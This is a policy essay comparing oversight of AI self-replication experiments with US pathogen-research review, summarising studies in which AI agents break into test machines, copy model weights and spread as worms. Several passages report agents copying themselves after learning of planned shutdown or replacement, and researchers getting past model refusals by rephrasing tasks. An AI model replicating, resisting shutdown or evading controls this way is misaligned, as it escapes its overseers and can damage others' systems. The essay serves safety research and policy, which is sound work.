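# Tiered oversight of research on AI self-replication: what pathogen research review offers

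## Self-replicating AI and the review of dangerous pathogen research

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets it run commands, use tools and work through a task in many steps. An agent self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself, or of another model standing in for it, on another computer without human help. Researchers have tested for parts of this ability since 2023, and in 2026 agents in their tests replicated onto machines they first had to break into. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that copied itself along a chain of vulnerable servers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes one that spread across a closed test network. A replication experiment is any test or study in which people ask an AI system to copy itself,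 or give it the means to.

Biologists have been doing this kind of work for longer. Viruses also copy themselves, and some laboratories make them more dangerous to study them. Since the 1970s, US scientists and officials have developed rules on who may do such work, what review it needs first, who funds it and how much of the results can be published. Those rules are an obvious source of ideas for overseeing AI replication experiments, but they have a troubled record. The US government has issued five main policies on dangerous pathogen research since 2012, and the White House ordered a replacement for one of them the day before it was due to take effect.

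The same question arises for AI systems that help build their own successors. A descendant is an AI system that another AI system produces, whether as an exact copy or in changed form. All the descendants of one starting system make up its lineage.

### What an agent needs to copy itself

An agent that copies itself has to move its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and GPT on their own servers and sell access over the internet. An agent built on Claude or GPT therefore cannot normally access its own weights, so the definition of self-replication allows it to use another model's weights. When Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT agents, they supplied the weights of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, for the agents to install.

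Weights are useless without inference software, which loads them and returns the model's answers. An agent also needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act. The new copy needs a prompt too, or it will do nothing. All of this needs suitable hardware. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the smaller models ran on a single data-centre graphics processor and the largest on two.

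The remaining requirement is access to another machine. Experimenters in earlier studies gave the agent a way in, but Air and colleagues made their agent find one. It looked for a web application on the target, found a flaw in it, used the flaw to extract a login name and password, logged in and checked that it had administrator rights. Then the agent, or a helper agent it had started, located the model files, copied them to the target, started the inference software there and sent the new copy a test request. The researchers counted the run as a success if the copy answered. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository, instead of copying them from its own machine.

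A self-replicating agent can spread without copying the whole model to every machine. Guan and colleagues designed their agent to install a full model on any captured machine with a graphics processor. On weaker devices, it installed only the surrounding software, which sent queries to a captured machine that had the model. These lighter copies can also attack other machines, but a rule that counted only transfers of weights would miss them.

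An agent would need more than this outside a laboratory. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides the problem into four abilities: obtaining the weights, deploying them on new machines, obtaining the money or computing power to run more copies, and persistence, which means keeping hold of those machines and staying out of human control. Laboratory set-ups often supply one or more of these, so a reported success means little unless the reader knows which ones were supplied.

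In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues used "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a similar set of abilities: making money, obtaining computing power, installing and improving oneself on new systems, and changing approach when a plan fails. They worked at METR, a nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals. A Fudan University paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), dates their proposal to July 2023.

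### Propagation, worms and written code

An AI that makes a single copy that answers a test request has self-replicated, but autonomous propagation also requires each copy to make further copies on new machines. Air and colleagues treat this as a separate and stricter test, in which the new copy must itself launch an attack on the next target. Propagation is harder to contain because stopping it requires finding every copy, rather than deleting a single stray one.

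Ordinary computer worms, which use no AI, have propagated without human help for decades. One of them, WannaCry, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017 and disrupted the UK's National Health Service. Guan and colleagues explain that an ordinary worm differs from an AI-driven one because its creators choose its methods of attack in advance. It carries a fixed set of exploits, so administrators can halt it by patching the flaws those exploits depend on. An AI-driven worm examines each target, works out an approach on the spot, and tries another if that fails. If a patch closes one route, the worm can still look for others.

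A model that only writes code has not self-replicated, even if the code concerns replication. Two of the twelve tasks that Kinniment and colleagues set in 2023 were to write a language-model agent and to write a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine reboots. Both are useful components of self-replication, but neither puts a working copy on another computer. The same goes for a model that drafts installation instructions for an engineer to carry out, because the engineer does the copying. Some cases will be less clear, such as when an engineer approves each of an agent's commands without reading them. The test is whether the agent could have finished without the person.

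### Capability and propensity

A system's capability is what it can do when told to, and its propensity is what it tends to do unasked. Kinniment and colleagues measured capability. When a model refused by writing that it could not complete a task, a human overseer replaced the sentence with one announcing a plan and let the model continue from there. Air and colleagues also measured capability. They explicitly told the agent to break in and replicate, and they left out refusals when they calculated success rates. These choices are sensible for testing whether a model could copy itself, but they give almost no information on whether it would.

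To study propensity, researchers give an agent some other task, arrange a situation in which copying itself would help, and watch what it does. For instance, they may let it learn that a newer model is about to replace it. Air and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models in that situation sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere. Such findings depend heavily on the scenario, and it is hard to know how far they carry over to others. Anyone deciding how tightly to contain a replication experiment would therefore do better to plan around capability, since a malicious user or a badly worded prompt can supply a motive that the model lacks.

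### The vocabulary of pathogen research

In genetics, "gain of function" refers to any mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Such mutations occur constantly in nature, and molecular biologists routinely induce them. A narrower meaning, work that makes a pathogen more dangerous, entered policy debates in 2011 with two federally funded projects on the H5N1 bird flu virus. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes the phrase as a catchall that has confused the public. In 2016, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, tried to reduce the confusion by proposing the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small subset of research that could produce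 a pathogen with pandemic potential.

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-science research that one can reasonably expect to yield information, products or technologies that others could misapply, posing a significant threat to public health or national security. This description comes from *High Risk Research* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The danger may lie in the published method as much as in the virus. One experiment can fall into both categories. For example, a study that makes the Ebola virus more harmful creates a virus that might escape and a method that others could misuse.

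A biosafety level is one of four grades of laboratory containment, based on the risks of the microbe and the work. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for agents such as the Ebola virus, which staff handle in sealed cabinets or while wearing suits with their own air supply. ("Agent" here means a microbe or toxin, not an AI agent.) The standard American reference on containment, which GAO describes as advisory, is a manual from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

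An institutional biosafety committee reviews certain biological experiments at a university or other research institution before they begin. Guidelines attached to NIH grants require institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material to register such a committee with the agency, according to NIH's comparison of its current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026).

### How US oversight developed

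No general federal law with enforceable penalties covers laboratory biosafety and biosecurity in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) names one partial exception, the Federal Select Agent Program, under which officials register and inspect anyone who holds certain listed pathogens and toxins. The rest consists of guidance, funding policy and self-governance, which accumulated in this order:

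- 1975: Scientists at the Asilomar conference in California agree on terms for resuming recombinant-DNA experiments.
- 1976: NIH issues its guidelines for recombinant-DNA research.
- 2004: The National Research Council's Fink report recommends review of "experiments of concern".
- 2012: The government issues its first DURC policy, on federal oversight.
- 2014: A companion DURC policy gives research institutions their own review duties.
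- October 2014: The White House pauses funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.
- 2017: The P3CO framework replaces the pause with review, before funding, of research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.
- May 2024: The White House combines oversight of DURC and enhanced pathogens in one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.
- 5 May 2025: Executive Order 14292 demands a replacement within 120 days and a halt to funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research".
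- 20 July 2026: The government issues the replacement, which bans federal funding of such research.

Scientists themselves started this sequence in July 1974, when a group around the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these were putting new resistance genes into bacteria and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacterial cells. *Trust in Science* reports that the participants at Asilomar then refined the ban and partly lifted it.

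Government took the later steps, often after a scare. The dispute over the H5N1 projects and a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories led to the 2014 pause. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, but the Congressional Research Service could not later determine which of the 36 projects first identified had stopped. The White House's January 2017 guidance was meant for every department that funded such work, but only the Department of Health and Human Services developed and released a review process in response, the P3CO framework of December 2017.

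The latest change is unfinished. The 2026 policy came more than ten months after the executive order's deadline, and it gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to tell institutions how to apply it. In late November, a list of regulatory changes kept by Harvard Medical School still showed no guidance from NIH, and projects that NIH had earlier flagged as potentially dangerous remained on hold. NIH is also rewriting its older guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend them from genetic engineering to biohazards in general, with different levels of oversight according to risk.

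### Four instruments

Oversight of pathogen research has used four instruments: risk categories, prior review, funding conditions and publication norms. None currently applies to AI self-replication experiments, because the rules concern biological agents. Even purely computational biology falls outside the ban in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

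A risk tier groups experiments by the harm they could do and sets how much review, containment and reporting they need. To assign a tier, biologists can start from the organism and the procedure. For an AI self-replication experiment, someone would have to decide how much weight to give the model, the harness and the network the agent runs on, and a change in any of these could move the experiment to another tier.

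In prior review, someone other than the researcher examines the plan before work begins. For the riskiest proposals that remain eligible for federal money, the U.S. Government now requires an assessment by a panel at the institution and then by a single national body, which should normally answer within 90 days. In AI research, by contrast, Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, and one chain of three successive copies took less than three hours. Reviewers would therefore have to approve a programme of work, with limits on what may vary within it, rather than each experiment.

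The other instruments depend mostly on funding conditions for enforcement. An institution that breaks the 2026 policy can lose its current federal grants and its eligibility for new life-science funding for up to five years. This threat is serious for a university but much weaker for an AI company that pays for its own research.

Publication norms govern what researchers print, withhold or share only with people they have vetted. They are the least binding of the four. The U.S. Government only suggests that journals consider stricter review of manuscripts on potentially dangerous work. In AI, researchers have so far largely made the choice themselves. Air and colleagues put their prompts and set-up scripts online for anyone to use, while Guan and colleagues withheld the worm's code and are working with the University of Toronto on a procedure for vetting people who ask to see it.

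## What the replication experiments did and found

Five research groups have run most of the experiments behind the debate on self-replicating AI: those at Fudan University in Shanghai, the UK's AISI, Palisade Research, the University of Toronto and Anthropic. Their main findings conflict. In December 2024 the Fudan group announced that AI had passed a "self-replicating red line", while AISI concluded in 2025 that leading models posed no credible threat of self-replication. Much of the conflict arises because the groups gave their agents different amounts of help, had them copy different things and counted different outcomes as success.

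### Copying with access already granted

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan first told an agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device. An assessment on the forum LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red*, puts the success rate above 50% over ten trials. One trial failed because the agent shut down its own process by mistake. The researchers also tried two harder cases. In one, they told the agent to copy itself when it learned of a planned shutdown. In the other, they told it to pass the instruction to replicate on to its copy. The LessWrong author found no success rates for either case.

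In March 2025 the group followed with a much broader test, described in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The researchers ran 32 open-weight models ten times each. They left out models such as GPT, whose copies would stop working if OpenAI switched off its servers. Each agent had to log in to a target device, transfer its weights and software, and start the model and the harness. A trial succeeded if both were running on the target and answering queries. Eleven models managed this. The smallest of these, with 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), succeeded in one trial out of ten. The success rate rose with size, reaching 70% at 123 billion parameters.

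The newest models in the sample came out in January 2025, more than a year before Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* brought the result to a wide audience in August 2026. In the main test, the researchers simply asked the agents to replicate. They used the threat of shutdown only in separate scenarios, although Wired links the 11 successes to prompts like "prevent yourself from being killed".

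The Fudan experiment probably measured competence at long computer tasks more than any special talent for replication. The agents started with their own weights on disk and legitimate access to the target, so they didn't have to steal anything or break in. Arguably, they did little more than copy files they already held, which is an easy programming task, and engineers install open-weight models on second machines every day. Still, 21 of the 32 models failed all ten times, and every model that succeeded scored above a certain level on LiveBench, a general test of language models.

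The easy access also helps to explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported much weaker results. The Fudan University group compares the findings and tasks on its project page, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*. DeepMind's agents had to obtain a machine from Google's commercial cloud, while Fudan's only had to pass a login service that the researchers had built on their own network for ethical reasons. But Fudan's test was stricter in one respect, because its agents had to copy their own weights and harness, whereas DeepMind and OpenAI asked theirs to install Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model.

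It is also unclear how much the harness contributed. In the paper, the group calls it generic, with no special design for dangerous capabilities, but on the project page it describes the same work as a new technique for drawing out as much capability as possible. If the second description is right, better software around the model explains part of the gap between Fudan's results and the companies'.

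UK AISI's RepliBench tested five leading models on the component skills of replication instead of complete replications, using 86 tasks in 20 families. The models could rent machines from cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy model weights out past simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that many companies require of new customers and to set up copies that keep running reliably.

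The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of 20 when the researchers used only the hardest variants. These scores are more generous than they sound. The measure is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

and this exceeds 50% once *p* is above about 6.7%. A model can therefore clear the bar on a task while failing more than nine attempts in ten.

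AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that good scores on the components do not mean an agent can complete a full replication. The agent has to perform the steps in sequence, and a mistake at any step can end the run. An agent that is 90% reliable at each of ten steps would finish only about 35% of the time. One RepliBench task, Recursive Replication, comes close to a full test because the agent must deploy copies across a network and those copies must then do the same. This task is in one of the areas where AISI found models weakest.

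*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares the Fudan and AISI studies. It rates autonomous replication weakly plausible on Fudan's evidence and weakly implausible on AISI's, and calls the evidence as a whole "speculative". It notes that neither group showed sustained replication through realistic obstacles, such as the need to acquire resources and evade detection. That reading is reasonable, but both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and the 2026 experiments went considerably further.

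### Breaking in first

Fudan's agents had permission to be on the target machine. Palisade Research, the Berkeley safety group that published the work by Air and colleagues in May 2026, took that permission away. These are the results for the first target, counting only copies that answered a test request:

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, refusals excluded | Success rate, all runs |
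|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
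| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The highest figure, 81%, is for Claude Opus 4.6, which installed Qwen on the target instead of itself, so the installed model had Qwen's abilities. Only the Qwen agents copied themselves. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, did so on a single graphics processor in a third of the runs it did not refuse.

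Air and colleagues conclude that the small model Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4, because both reached 33%, but the comparison is loose. The two models had 48 and 36 runs respectively, so the 95% confidence interval for each figure is roughly 20% to 50%. Their tasks also differed, since GPT-5.4 had to move and start a much larger model. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so someone who just gave it these prompts would have seen a working copy in about one run in seven. Refusals are not a dependable safeguard, however, because the Qwen models often refused too and the researchers could get round this by presenting the task differently.

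The Claude agents rarely failed at breaking in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it obtained the weights on the target in only eight and produced two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. All of the improvement therefore came in moving large files and getting a model to start. The open-weight models often failed earlier. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, gained full control of the target in only 28 of the 48 runs it did not refuse. When these models failed during copying, it was usually because transfers timed out or the agent ran out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

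Palisade also tested whether a copy could make the next copy. In most of these runs, the researchers saved the state of a captured machine and launched the next attack from it themselves. From these saved machines, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against the second target and 6% against the third, again excluding refusals. Multiplying these rates by the 19% for the first target suggests that this model would complete a chain of three about once in a thousand starts.

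The more striking demonstration used Qwen3.6-27B on machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one prompt to the agent on the first machine, and its successive copies took over the other three without further help. They had configured each machine in advance so that the next target was easy to find. The demonstration shows that an unaided chain can happen, but a single run provides very little evidence of how often it would.

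The targets were also easy. Each ran one web application with one simple flaw, and none had intrusion detection or the other layers of defence that companies normally use. The prompt named the target, so no agent had to search the internet for a vulnerable machine with a suitable graphics processor. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, likened such test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly expected a much less frightening outcome in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

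Palisade also built a public simulator to estimate how fast such agents could spread if nothing stopped them. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, it uses the measured copying times and success rates, and assumes that each copy goes on to make more copies and that targets never run out. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. Because the copies compound, growing from one to 13,000 takes between 13 and 14 doublings, or one roughly every 53 minutes.

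The researchers present this as an upper limit, because the test machines had weak defences and the agents knew which ones to attack. The Opus figure also depends on growth continuing at Opus's rate beyond the first generation. That would require the agent to have Opus's own weights to copy, and Anthropic does not release them. In the experiment, Opus's copies ran Qwen, which succeeded far less often than Opus did.

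### Spreading through a network

Guan and colleagues in Toronto measured propagation directly by releasing an AI-driven worm from one machine into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which included servers, workstations and small connected devices. They left it alone for seven days and repeated the experiment 15 times. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and placed a working copy on 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies in any run reached seven generations, and the longest chain in each run averaged about five.

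The paper says the 23.1 captured machines make up 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% appears to be the number of captured machines divided by the number of vulnerabilities found. The paper's figure for the share of machines that received a copy, 61.8%, is correct.

Once this worm controlled a machine, it nearly always managed to copy itself there, whereas many of Palisade's agents failed at that step. One reason is that the worm often had less to copy, since it did not copy the model to devices without a graphics processor. It also had a week to keep trying. Individual attacks often failed, and Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's resilience to the number of copies that could keep attacking a difficult target until one succeeded.

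The result also depended on the harness, the software around the model. The team used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor, a kind that earlier evaluators had dismissed as too weak for this work. The team argues that such models reason well enough but lack technical knowledge, which the harness can supply. For example, the worm exploited three vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training ended, because it could read the published advisories during the run. The team has withheld the harness, so outsiders cannot yet check how much of the result depends on it.

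The network was much easier to attack than a real one. The researchers planted at least one exploitable weakness on every machine, a density they describe as artificial, and installed no active defences. They also supplied the worm's initial computing power from machines outside the network, which they treated as already captured. But they limited the worm by giving it no means of hiding and declining to make improvements that would only have helped conceal it. A criminal group would not limit a worm this way, so the results are not an upper limit on what a worm of this kind could do.

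The Toronto worm provides a check on Palisade's simulator. It took a week to spread from one machine to about 20, a number Opus would pass in around four hours at the simulator's pace. Some of the difference comes from the worm's smaller model and the size of its network, where targets soon run short. But the worm also had to find its targets and work out how to attack them, and it often failed, which is closer to what an agent would face elsewhere.

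### Small models on cheap devices

The Toronto worm could use weak devices only by borrowing a graphics processor elsewhere. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined whether a replicator could manage without such hardware. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Their October paper combines several experiments, none of which alone shows a small model spreading by itself from one cheap device to the next.

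One experiment tested whether the hardware was sufficient. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, connected them and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across all of them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a thousand tokens of reasoning would take about 43 minutes. According to a Chinese press report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), the researchers themselves divided the model among the boxes, so this part involved no replication.

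The same report cites a calculation based on Kimwolf, a real botnet that at its peak controlled more than two million devices, mostly cheap boxes and routers of this sort. In groups of 15, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with a combined output equal to that of only about 40 data-centre graphics processors. An attacker would gain little computing power this way, but the copies would be dangerous because defenders would have no central point at which to shut them down.

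Another experiment tested whether a small agent could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware, the step where many of Palisade's runs had failed. An agent with 9 billion parameters got Llama 3.1-8B, an older open-weight model from Meta, running on 8 of 9 hardware types. This matters because a worm spreading through household devices would meet many kinds of processor and operating system. The experiment tested only this step, and the agent did not have to find or break into anything.

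The complete sequence required a stronger agent. Zhou and Freeman report that GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, and stronger models can replicate end to end in simplified tests. On an isolated network of eight emulated Android devices, GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven in the other. But the researchers had left a debugging port on the devices open without a password. They therefore treat the result as an upper bound, and Saxton quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

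Here too the agent installed Llama 3.1-8B instead of its own weights. The Fudan group had included that model among its 32, but it was not one of the 11 that succeeded, all of which had at least 14 billion parameters. The Toronto results suggest that a better harness might improve its performance, but the model left on each device was almost certainly much less able to continue the spread than the model that installed it.

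Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close quickly. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the individual steps, but they make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. Zhou and Freeman think such a replicator might need days to double in number. Their forecast is based on performance on the simplified tests, so it does not predict when a small model could spread among devices whose owners had closed the debugging port.

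Smaller models also run faster on cheap hardware, but they are less competent. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second, more than 30 times as fast as the larger model on the TV boxes. But it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the short list of devices it had just read. This was an informal test with six prompts, but such errors would quickly derail an agent completing a long series of steps.

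### What each group counted as success

A percentage from one of these studies means little beside a percentage from another unless the reader knows what the researchers were counting.

| Experiment | How the agent got access | What it copied | What counted as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2025 | Login on the researchers' own network | Its own weights and harness | Model and harness running on the target and answering queries | 11 of 32 models succeeded in ten trials each |
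| UK AISI, 2025 | Varied by task | Varied by task | Completing separate tasks | Best model above 50% pass@10 on 15 of 20 task families |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Broke in through a planted flaw | Qwen weights and a harness | The new copy answers a test request | 81% for Claude Opus 4.6; 33% for GPT-5.4 and for Qwen3.6-27B |
| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Broke in through planted weaknesses | Harness, plus the model where hardware allowed | An independent copy starts on the machine | 20.4 of 33 machines in seven days, on average |
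| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | Debugging port left open | Llama 3.1-8B and a harness | The agent gets a model running on each device and continues to the next | All 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials |

Fudan's headline figure counts every model that succeeded at least once in ten trials, while Palisade reported the share of individual runs that succeeded. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of the Palisade runs it did not refuse, which would give it an 88% chance of at least one success in ten, so Fudan's method would very probably count it as able to self-replicate. The Toronto figure is a share of machines, and the worm could attack each machine any number of times within the week. Its 62% therefore doesn't show that the worm was less capable than Palisade's Claude agent, which had a figure of 81%.

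The groups also disagree about what a copy is. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* requires the copy to have the same functions as the original and to survive without it. The paper excludes installing a different open-weight model, because that model might be unable to replicate further. By this standard, neither Claude Opus 4.6's 29 successes nor GLM-5.2's spread across the eight devices counts as self-replication. The Toronto worm's lighter copies would be borderline, since they depend on a captured graphics processor elsewhere but can switch to another if they lose the first.

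Fudan's definition suits the question of whether a model could escape and persist as itself, but it is too narrow for someone responsible for containing an experiment. A capable agent that fills a network with weaker models has still taken over the network, and the weaker models may also be able to do harm. This is a good reason to count copying a stand-in model as self-replication, provided that researchers state which model did the copying and which one ended up on the target.

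### Copying without being told to

These headline figures all measure capability, and the evidence on propensity is harder to interpret. The Fudan group reports successful runs in which an agent working on an unrelated task noticed a plan to shut it down and copied itself before that could happen.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two tests based on ordinary operational work. In one, the agent has to balance the load on a service running across several machines. In the other, an automated process periodically scales down running services to reclaim resources, and the researchers watch whether the agent copies itself in response. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study of this type in which more than half the models attempted to self-replicate under operational pressure.

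Such results need careful interpretation, because starting extra copies of a service is a normal way to handle heavy load. An agent that does so may be doing its job, and the worrying cases are those where it exceeds a limit or ignores an instruction. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the success rate it measured on replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals instructing an AI to spread than about an AI deciding to do so.

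## Whether replication experiments resemble gain-of-function experiments

Clark (2026) described the Toronto worm in *Import AI 467*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, and two readers commented that it reminded them of gain-of-function research. One of them also objected that publishing the work amounted to giving out a prompt for building such a worm. That objection is unfair to Guan and colleagues, who withheld the code and part of the design.

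The comparison is older than the worm. In the forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, the author used the term for work that gives AI systems abilities "no sane person" would want them to have, and wondered how anyone could test safety measures without it. One commenter replied that all technology gives matter new functions, so what counts is how dangerous the function is. The commenter was right, and the label therefore can't settle how to oversee an experiment. The case for borrowing from pathogen oversight rests on four premises:

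1. Something that copies itself can do harm far beyond the experiment.
2. The experiment can create or draw out the ability it measures.
3. The people who run the experiment do not bear the full cost of an accident.
4. Review beforehand lowers expected harm by more than it costs in lost knowledge.

If all four hold, someone other than the researchers should examine a replication experiment before it starts. The four hold much better for some experiments than for others.

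### Harm beyond the laboratory

Most laboratory accidents stay local. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) argues that scientists can do almost all infectious-disease research with negligible risk of an epidemic, except for work that creates new microbes likely to make people seriously ill and spread efficiently among them. A computer worm can also spread far from where it started. NotPetya, a worm that used no AI, caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017. An AI-driven worm runs on the machines it captures, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing, as Guan and colleagues point out.

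The usual objection to the comparison is that copying alone does not make a system dangerous. A 2025 paper cited by Live Science argues that a system's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools matter far more. But biologists also distinguish how well a pathogen spreads from how much harm it does. The common cold spreads very well, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's definition would exclude it because it rarely does serious harm.

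The objection therefore limits the premise to some replication experiments but doesn't refute it. An agent that must break into each machine does damage at every step, even if it has no further goal. The Fudan agents had permission to log in to their targets, and their copying harmed nobody. Rules modelled on pathogen oversight are much easier to justify for experiments in which the agent must break in.

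### Finding an ability or making one

The two H5N1 bird flu projects that started the gain-of-function dispute produced the danger they were investigating. Virologists disagreed about whether the virus could adapt to spread among mammals. According to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam passed a modified strain from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air, a change that took as few as five additional mutations. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu and got a similar result.

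The Toronto researchers did something comparable. Their agent kept making errors when it tried to install itself on unfamiliar machines, so they wrote special replication tools for it. With these tools, it copied itself to 88% of the machines it had captured. The tools made the agent better at replicating without changing the model's weights. Guan and colleagues also cite work in which other researchers improved a 32-billion-parameter model's performance by over 40% with only eight hours of computing on a data-centre graphics processor. They did this partly by training the model on its own output, and such training is closer to passing a virus through ferrets.

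The model was public and anyone could have written the same tools, so the experiment arguably created no new ability. This weakens the comparison with gain-of-function research somewhat, because AI companies will go on releasing more capable models whether or not anyone tests them for replication, whereas an engineered virus may never arise outside the laboratory. But the H5N1 mutations could also have arisen in nature, and critics still worried that the published papers would spare a malicious reader the work of finding them. AI experiments can likewise be judged by how much work they would save someone who wanted to cause harm. Giving a standard agent a prompt and a target saves very little, while building a harness that turns a weak model into a working worm could save months.

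### Who pays for an accident

If an engineered virus escaped, it would put people everywhere at risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby complain that one country usually learns of experiments that create such viruses in another only when a journal publishes them. They want people without a personal stake to direct the risk assessment, as in peer review.

A selection effect also arises even when everyone acts in good faith. Researchers who think an experiment is too dangerous don't run it, so those who run it tend to rate the risk lowest. Some of them will be right, but as a group they will probably be too optimistic.

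However, the Toronto team acted responsibly even though no rule required it to, consulting several university offices and informing Canadian government bodies. Researchers also receive only part of the benefit of their work, since a warning about AI worms helps every network owner. Left to themselves, they might run too few useful experiments as well as too many dangerous ones.

That is a fair point, but it supports having an outside reviewer who weighs both the benefits and the risks. Guan and colleagues write that they and their university had to design new procedures for such research. They recommend that other experts review containment plans separately from the scientific results, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and a way to shut the experiment down.

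### What review costs

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, take their standard from the Nuremberg Code on research ethics. Under it, an experiment that puts lives at risk must offer benefits that outweigh the danger and that can't be obtained more safely. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that forgoing a risky experiment never means doing nothing, because the same money and staff could go to other work on the disease. For AI used in biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise recommends weighing safer alternatives before research begins.

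Virologists still disagree about what the H5N1 experiments achieved. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, told Undark that the important mutations all lay in one surface protein, and that health agencies now give priority to viruses with changes there. Lipsitch doubts that mutations found in a laboratory predict what will happen in nature. The 2009 pandemic strain lacked one mutation that scientists had treated as a warning sign, so anyone relying on that mutation would have rated the strain as less dangerous.

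The drawbacks of review are easier to see. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, described colleagues who had to stop work for up to six months while officials assessed the risk. The same delay would do more damage in AI. The Claude models that Air and colleagues tested improved so much within nine months that a model could easily be out of date by the time reviewers approved testing it after six months.

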